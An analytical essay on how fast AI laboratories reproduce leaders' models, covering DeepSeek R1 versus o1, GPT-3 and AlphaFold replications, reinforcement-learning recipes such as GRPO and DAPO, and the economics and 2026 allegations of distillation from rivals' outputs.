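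When R1 came out, some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its training costs. Ege Erdil considered this implausible in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. But Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), still thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

Ho gives Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ operations for training R1, and a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a "speculative" entry in its database may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. If the same margin applies here, o1 could have taken anything from a third of R1's compute to 300 times as much. R1 probably did take less, but the tenfold difference is too uncertain to rely on.

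It is less uncertain that only a small share of R1's compute went into reasoning. Epoch AI estimated this at about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 15% of R1's total, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. DeepSeek's costs suggest an even smaller share, since the $294,000 for reasoning training was only about 5% of the combined cost of V3 and R1. Because reasoning training took so little compute, a developer with a strong base model could add it cheaply, and the leader could quickly do more of it. OpenAI says it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, and it announced o3 a month before R1 came out.

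### Why it took only months

The base model mattered a great deal. In its early experiments, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two small models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but more repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. Larger models improved, though by different amounts. After more than 10,000 steps of similar training, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba reached 47% on AIME, 31 points below R1-Zero.

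GRPO's formula helps to explain this, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. V3-Base began with an AIME score of 15.6%, so on questions of that difficulty it would get two or three of its 16 answers right on average. A model with a 1% chance on each attempt would get all 16 wrong 85% of the time, and most of its training would be wasted. Model size is not the only factor, however. DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and it reached 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

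Being able to add reasoning to an existing model also helped followers catch up. Ho points out that a follower who learns a leader's method on the day of release still has to do a training run, which might take three months while the leader moves further ahead. This delay is a serious obstacle when the advance is in pre-training. But DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it was building anyway, and the final runs took less than two weeks.

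Before o1, DeepSeek's researchers had also published GRPO, earlier in 2024, and used rule-based rewards for mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. Some followers had therefore started before o1-preview's release in September, and counting only the months after it leaves out part of their work.

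The method also turned out to be simple. DeepSeek got better results from rewarding only the final answer than from two harder methods it tried. One was rewarding individual steps of reasoning, which OpenAI had published research on, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. The other was a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, but there were too many possible continuations to search. If o1's performance had depended on one of these harder methods, followers would probably have needed longer.

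Knowing that reasoning training worked must have helped too, but it is difficult to say how much. Ho compares the effect to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, the others know it is possible and put their effort into repeating it. OpenAI's graphs were especially encouraging, since they suggested that accuracy would keep rising with further training, which helps a developer decide whether to continue a run or abandon it. But nobody can know how long DeepSeek would have taken without the graphs, and its earlier work suggests it would have tried something similar.

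The most disputed explanation is that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI alleged after R1's release. When the Nature paper came out, DeepSeek denied that R1 had depended on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues state that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have indirectly picked up some of those models' knowledge.

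Any text from OpenAI's models in V3-Base's training data could have made the base model stronger, but it is unlikely to have supplied R1-Zero's reasoning. The data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and even then OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. Earlier OpenAI models did not produce the long, self-correcting chains that R1-Zero learned to write. However, the evidence about the training data comes from DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect it. Other groups later reproduced parts of R1's method, which makes it more credible that reinforcement learning produced most of the reasoning ability.

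The shortest reported time for any follower is hearsay. Ho writes in a note that he heard Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, and that this "doesn't sound crazy" to him. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out more than five months after o1-preview. If the story is true, Anthropic had the basic method early and spent most of that time on other work, such as scaling it up or preparing a product. Ho adds that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so Anthropic would have been more than two weeks behind.

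## How soon are published and unpublished methods reproduced?

How soon others can follow a leader depends on more than how much the leader publishes. OpenAI revealed little about o1 beyond the idea behind it, and DeepSeek matched o1-preview in 130 days. OpenAI had been much more open about GPT-3 in 2020, but no one who tried to copy it succeeded for two years.

### GPT-3 and its copies

Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3's capabilities spread in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which draws on case studies of nine models and exchanges with about 30 experts. He called a model GPT-3-like if its developer had trained it to predict text using at least 10²³ operations, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. It also had to be dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. Under his stricter definition of a replication, the developer had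 to train a model with the same architecture from scratch and get within 2% of GPT-3's results on the same benchmarks.

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months later but did not publish it until December 2021. Outsiders therefore saw a lag of 19 months. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published about four months earlier and DeepMind nine months earlier, which would have made the lag 14 months.

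The first publicly known GPT-3-like model was HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver announced in May 2021. It was not obvious that it was as good as GPT-3. VentureBeat's *Naver trained a GPT-3-like Korean language model* quotes the newsletter writer Jack Clark, who was waiting for more technical details before deciding whether the two were comparable.

Meta released the first successful replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, in May 2022. It scored about 2% lower than the original on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met Cottier's definition. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Soon afterwards BigScience, a research collaboration, released BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. But in mid-November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody had yet released a clearly better model that anyone could download.

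Meta copied GPT-3 quickly. According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published its paper about four months after training ended. The project therefore started roughly 16 months after OpenAI's paper came out. Most of the 23-month delay between the two papers passed before a company with enough chips decided to copy GPT-3 and share the result.

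Cottier thinks compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering skill. He estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% interval from 3 to 81. The team also needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, wanted to replicate GPT-3 and got free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, but it managed only a 20-billion-parameter model, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

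Missing information caused shorter delays. OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, but not its training software. Cottier's best guess is that the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks. The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by about another month, but using OpenAI's published hyperparameters saved it about a month. These are rough estimates, and the interval for the two-month delay is one to six months.

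Other companies' publications filled some of the gaps. Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for training very large models on many chips, and Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which developers publish tools, smaller models and datasets that together make it easier to reproduce a model that its owner keeps closed. He also cites a graduate student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. The student said that a high-school student could do the same with Nvidia's code and enough money.

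Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a GPT-3-like model. Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improve with size. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind had already begun scaling up its language models, but one of its researchers told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

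### AlphaFold 2 from an outline

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a good test case for partial disclosure. After DeepMind presented it in late 2020, a small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains that the team knew AlphaFold 2's general design. AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure directly from a set of related protein sequences. It uses attention, which lets a neural network weigh how strongly each part of its input bears on the others, and its final component is designed to handle rotations of the protein correctly.

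The RoseTTAFold team did not know AlphaFold 2's detailed architecture, the errors DeepMind had trained it to minimise, or DeepMind's other training techniques. DeepMind published these details on 15 July 2021, the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper came out, so RoseTTAFold is an example of what a good team could do in seven months with only an outline.

RoseTTAFold was a less accurate copy of AlphaFold 2. On proteins from CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition in predicting protein structures, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on average and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, according to figures Ho read off a graph. The score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one.

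Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. Its developers trained it on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips for four weeks, and Ho assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. His result implies a top speed of about 30 trillion operations a second for each chip, but a V100 can reach 125 trillion in the mode designed for neural networks. With that top speed, the same calculation gives 5.8 × 10²¹ operations, almost twice AlphaFold 2's total, so RoseTTAFold may not have saved any compute.

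### What the R1 paper left out

DeepSeek was more open about R1 than OpenAI had been about GPT-3, since it published the weights as well as the method. But DeepSeek withheld the training data and many of the settings, as Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. Other groups had to assemble their own data, and by May 2025 they had published at least 16 collections of problems with checkable answers, ranging from about 1,000 problems to 773,000.

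R1 was too large for most of these groups to reproduce, so several copied the smaller experiment in which DeepSeek had trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B to score 47% on AIME. Anyone with enough chips could start from the same model and try to reach the same score.

A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University did so within eight weeks of R1's release. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, report that their first attempt with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had published, reached only 30%. They then made five changes, one after another:

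| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run | 47% |
| GRPO without changes | 30% |
| + Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| + Replace questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong | 50% |

Two of the changes concern length. By default, an answer that exceeds the maximum length set by developers counts as wrong even if the reasoning was sound, which teaches the model to avoid long but good reasoning. Yu and colleagues first ignored such answers, then introduced a penalty that increases gradually as an answer approaches the limit.

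At the usual clipping limit of 1.2, a single update can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, while a token at 90% can become almost certain. This makes unusual steps hard to learn, and the model's answers to a question soon become nearly identical. Raising the limit to 1.28 kept the answers more varied.

GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. Weighting all tokens equally let the model learn more from good long answers and penalized rambling ones more heavily.

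The last change removes the questions that GRPO learns nothing from. Yu and colleagues kept drawing questions until every question in the batch had both right and wrong answers. This added eight points, more than any other change, though the gain might have differed if they had made the changes in another order.

They suspect that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details. But in March 2025, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, matched DeepSeek's results using the same Alibaba starting model and PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO was meant to replace. Their model scored 48.1% on AIME, 92.2% on MATH500 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with DeepSeek's 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%. This suggests that there was no single missing trick.

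Hu and colleagues had to discover for themselves that PPO was stable only with a particular setting for how it passes credit for a correct answer back to earlier tokens. This fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO needs careful tuning. They also found that training on the 7,500 problems in the MATH dataset soon stopped helping, so they assembled 129,000 problems, then finished with extra training on about 13,000 that the model nearly always got wrong. Like Yu and colleagues, they dropped the part of DeepSeek's formula that penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself.

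Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. Their 1,200 steps therefore used about 9.8 million answers. If DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model with R1-Zero's settings, its roughly 10,000 steps used about 5.1 million. Yu and colleagues' claim to have needed half as many steps as DeepSeek is better supported, because each of their steps also used 512 answers.

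The MATH500 score may also be too high. Hu and colleagues took some of their problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public dataset. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers have found that this dataset and several others overlap with MATH500.

Both teams released their code and data, so the next group could start from a working system. But the experiment they reproduced used a model about a twentieth of R1's size.

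### A trillion parameters

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters, more than R1 has. The team, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and several Chinese universities, published their method in July 2026, 18 months after R1's release. They write that a lack of compute had limited most earlier studies to small models.

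A detailed public account took 18 months to appear, but other companies probably trained large models this way much sooner. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's paper the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model. It adds that Alibaba followed the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and the electronics company Xiaomi followed it for the small MiMo-7B.

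Larger models brought problems that the R1 paper could not have solved for everyone. Developers usually generate a model's answers with one program and update its parameters with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Tang and colleagues found that these differences build up over long answers until training collapses. They corrected for this by comparing the two programs' probabilities directly and limiting the effect of large differences.

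They also had trouble with answer length. At first they gave every token equal weight, much as Yu and colleagues had done, because this encouraged the model to write out its reasoning. Later, equal weighting made answers grow without limit, so they went back to averaging within each answer. So a setting that works in one run can cause trouble in a longer or larger one, and even a complete recipe may need to be worked out again at a new scale.

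Tang and colleagues nevertheless call their changes simple and attribute much of the model's ability to its size. If they are right, the main obstacle for most groups was compute, as it had been with GPT-3.

### Who still publishes?

The leading laboratories have become more secretive about their best models. In all of Cottier's case studies, which run from 2020 to 2022, developers published the architecture, the hyperparameters and details of the training process. OpenAI disclosed none of these for o1 in 2024. In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more closed on average, partly to protect their lead.

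Anthropic's redactions to METR's report in 2026 also suggest that laboratories are sharing less about their leading models. Meta used to release its best models as open weights, but it kept Muse Spark closed. These are decisions by a few companies rather than a count of papers, and the laboratories may still publish as much as before on other subjects. But the decisions concern the models that followers most want to copy.

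Followers publish more of their methods than the leading laboratories do, but not all of them. DeepSeek has published GRPO, the R1 method and a more efficient form of attention, and Moonshot published a paper on its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. Yu and colleagues complained in March 2025 that developers had concealed the key details of training in their reports on six reasoning models, including R1 and Kimi k1.5 as well as o1, Grok 3 and Google's model. The *Nature* version of DeepSeek's R1 paper later supplied some of the missing details.

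Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that Chinese developers deliberately share ideas and build on their rivals' work, which helps good methods spread quickly. Tang and colleagues, for example, calculated rewards using DeepSeek's published method, took their main training formula from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, and trained their model with Nvidia's Megatron software. The same kind of cascade had helped Meta copy GPT-3.

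The leaders can read these papers too. Ho argues that this limits how much publication helps followers close the gap, since a leader with ten times the compute can adopt the same improvement. Followers may also stop sharing as they become more successful. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Baidu, by contrast, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after seeing the success of R1.

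### Does disclosure shorten the delay?

| What was public | Original | Reproduction | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The idea and some results | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Level on general indexes |
| An outline of the design | AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | About 7 months | 80% against 90% |
| Full paper | GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, finished December 2020 | 7 months | Better |
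| Full paper | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | About 2% worse |
| Paper and weights | R1-Zero's method on a 32-billion-parameter model, January 2025 | DAPO, March 2025 | 8 weeks | 50% against 47% |
| Paper and weights | R1-Zero, January 2025 | Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, July 2026 | 18 months | Larger model, same approach |

Methods that were disclosed more fully were not always reproduced sooner. GPT-3 came with a full paper but took longer to match than o1. However, GPT-3 required an enormous training run by the standards of 2020, while DeepSeek could match o1 by adding reasoning to a model it was already building. The quickest reproduction in the table was also by far the smallest of the language models. The table has too few cases, and they differ too much in cost and difficulty, to show how much disclosure matters.

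The delays within each project are better evidence. Cottier's estimates suggest that missing code and data delayed EleutherAI by about three months in all, but that missing code delayed Meta by only two weeks. Yu and colleagues took less than two months to find what they needed to match DeepSeek's score. Fuller disclosure would therefore probably have saved weeks or a few months for a team with enough compute and experience. RoseTTAFold's lower score suggests that fuller disclosure can also make the copy better.

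Disclosure may matter more for how many developers can follow. The companies that produced reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, including Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, already had strong models. After DeepSeek published its method and weights, university groups and small companies trained reasoning models too, some with only 1.5 billion parameters. Cottier saw the same pattern with GPT-3. He doubts that OpenAI's publications made much difference to Google or DeepMind, beyond showing that scaling worked, but they helped Meta and EleutherAI. Secrecy like OpenAI's about o1 is therefore likely to delay smaller developers for longer than it delays OpenAI's closest rivals.

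## How much does training on a leader's outputs help a follower?

A laboratory that keeps its methods secret still sells its models' answers, and competitors can train their own models on them. People now call this distillation, but the word originally referred to a narrower technique that passes on more information and that outside customers usually can't use.

### Probabilities and written text

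Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In a language model, it works as follows. The stronger model, called the teacher, gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature softens the probabilities, meaning it brings them closer together. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At a temperature of 2, they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

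The weaker model, called the student, calculates its own probabilities qᵢ for the same text at the same temperature. Training then reduces this loss:

L = T² Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The loss is zero when student and teacher agree on every token, and it grows as they diverge. The factor T² makes up for the weaker corrections that softened probabilities produce. Softening helps because the teacher's unlikely choices contain information too. If the student is quite wrong about the third token, the error could add little to the loss at a temperature of 1, but the same relative error adds several times as much at 2.

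The follower needs the teacher's probabilities to calculate this loss, but companies that sell access to closed models provide only text, as Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The student therefore trains on whichever token y the teacher wrote, with the loss −log q_y. In the example, that token is usually the first one, which reveals nothing about how the teacher ranked the other two. The teacher would write the third token only about once in 63 attempts. With thousands of attempts at the same passage, the frequencies would approach the teacher's probabilities, but in practice nearly every passage is different. The student can still learn much the same thing from text, but it needs more of it because the signal is noisier.

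A follower can check the answers from a leader's model and discard the wrong ones before training on the rest. The most valuable text is the model's reasoning, since an answer alone doesn't show the follower's model how to reach it. Followers can also use a leader's model to write practice problems, grade their own model's work or clean up existing data. Lambert thinks most distillation is routine data processing of this kind.

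### From ChatGPT's style to R1's reasoning

In 2023 there was good reason to think that training on a leader's written outputs helped a follower little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard benchmarks, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT unless the imitation data covered the task well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but had not gained its knowledge. Adding more imitation data did not help much, but using a larger base model did, so the researchers advised open-weight developers to concentrate on improving their base models.

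By January 2025, base models were much stronger, and teacher models produced long chains of reasoning that a program could check. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. At about 5,000 tokens each, the examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, roughly 27 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues' largest set. The table shows results for the four models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and for a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone from the same 32-billion-parameter starting point as one of them.

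| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

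DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, so the results show what a follower can achieve with text alone. The text did include R1's complete reasoning, which customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally see. In a note to his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho instead writes that DeepSeek used R1's full probabilities, but this doesn't match the paper's description.

Distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on AIME, 7 on GPQA Diamond and 3 on MATH. It also took far less compute to train the student. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1, though it excludes the compute Alibaba had already used to pre-train the student. DeepSeek concluded that a small model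 does better by learning from a large one than through its own large-scale reinforcement learning, but that advancing beyond the teacher may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

As the students got smaller, they lost some skills much faster than others. Between 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the MATH score fell by only 10 points, while the AIME score fell by more than half. The MATH scores may have held up partly because the two smallest students started from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, which has four-option questions, the smallest model scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of skills.

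### Several times less compute?

Ho tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. He starts with models distilled from R1, which needed several times less pre-training compute for a given score on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude less on MATH. These savings differ too much between the two tests to show much about general ability, so Ho looks for examples in which a model kept about 95% of its performance across many tests.

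Ho finds two examples of distillation. Olmo 3, a fully open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, judging by how fast they run, but are only slightly worse on various benchmarks. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 about 56% of the time. Ho admits that the mini models do considerably worse on some other tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

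Savings in tokens and in parameters are hard to combine, and both examples probably overstate how much distillation helps. OpenAI owns both teacher and student, so it can use the teacher's full probabilities, which an outside follower can't. Some of the gain on MATH must come from reasoning itself rather than the teacher, because the 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.6% by reinforcement learning alone. "Several-fold" is therefore a guess with some evidence behind it. Ho doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need more than three times what it had.

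### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek since the release of R1. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, The News reported. Google disclosed extraction campaigns against its own models the same month, according to Just Security. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that Chinese AI firms were behind the campaigns all three companies had reported.

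Anthropic gave the most detail. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, the company made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, and its figures were far higher. The table combines the February figures with the September ones in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

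| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

In February, Anthropic said it had matched the accounts to each company "with high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The best evidence that a company was using Claude's answers for training concerns MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company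 released the model it was working on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

This evidence would show who sent the requests but not how much their models improved. Some of the exchanges may never have become training data. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. Anthropic also said Alibaba had used Claude as an assistant for research on model architecture and reinforcement learning, which would help a follower in a way other than supplying training data.

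Anthropic also has an interest here, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on chip sales to China. In its February post, it argues that followers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but outsiders can't check that claim against Anthropic's logs.

According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI made a new accusation on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign begun in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed the core of it to people linked to Moonshot. The technology news site The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek model had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published records that would confirm this.

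Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek denied in 2025 that R1 had depended on rivals' outputs.

The US government has taken the American companies' side. ASIS International reports that in an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematically mining American models since 2024. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of generating training data for R1 this way, and said it had falsely claimed to have used very little computing power. The agencies advised American companies to improve detection, change how their models respond to suspected distillers and share what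 they learn.

The advisory did not include legal action, and a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. The specialist thinks this is why American companies have lobbied governments instead of suing. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

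### From exchanges to tokens

The size of these campaigns in tokens depends on the length of an exchange, which Anthropic did not publish. Ho assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, so ten million exchanges, a conservative figure for MiniMax, would contain 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. For comparison, Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on 20 billion tokens of example answers, and Lambert, who worked on the model, thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable. He concludes that Moonshot and MiniMax had enough text to improve their post-training meaningfully.

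At Ho's assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and thought a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing. The 12.1 million exchanges Anthropic reported in September would contain 121 billion tokens, which could have a larger effect. But those exchanges date from July 2026, so they can't have contributed to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April.

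On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the text on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. That order of magnitude is plausible, because Anthropic later said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. The amount of useful new text could still be much smaller. An agent working on a long task usually resends the whole conversation at each step, so consecutive exchanges can contain mostly the same words.

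### Why a good teacher isn't enough

Training on more text from a better model doesn't reliably produce a better student. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert says that researchers have repeatedly failed to show that the strongest model makes the best teacher. One of the best public collections of reasoning examples still came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a very old model by then. He isn't sure that training on reasoning from Claude or Gemini would make his own laboratory's Olmo model smarter. One possible reason is that the student's earlier training suits some teachers better than others. A follower therefore has to do its own research to benefit from a leader's outputs.

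Lambert and Brand also point out that anyone can distil from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, whose reasoning is openly available. If distillation were enough, many other developers would have caught up with those models, but they haven't.

The main reason is probably that a follower still needs large-scale reinforcement learning. The leader's outputs can get the follower's model started on an unfamiliar kind of task, but the model must then generate millions of attempts itself, which takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as reinforcement learning has grown, and estimates that it can gain a follower a few months in a specific area. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), he writes that people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook the environments, or collections of practice tasks, that developers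 build and buy for reinforcement learning.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead that distillation becomes more useful as reinforcement learning grows, because a leader's model can also mark the student's attempts. Lambert objects that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that marking them with a leading closed model would be slow and extremely expensive. A model trained specifically to mark attempts might also work just as well.

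Cost may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Exame, citing Fortune, gives Claude Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens. At that price, writing 1,000 tokens about each of 30 million attempts would cost $1.5 million. Reading the attempts would cost extra, probably much more if they were long. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, so followers have also tried this kind of grading on some scale. But Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that these grades were used directly in a reinforcement learning run, and nobody has published a comparison showing that a leader's model grades better than a cheaper one.

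### Skills the leader filters out

A model trained on another model's outputs can learn only from the answers that model gives. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so their tests measured skills that ordinary customers could hardly have reached.

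The conjecture is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence. Chinese models have trailed American ones in hacking since at least early 2025, and K3 may have had less hacking training, whichever model's outputs it learned from. Fable 5 came out only in June, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to use its answers before announcing K3 in July. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions only one distillation case that involved a model of Fable's or Mythos's class.

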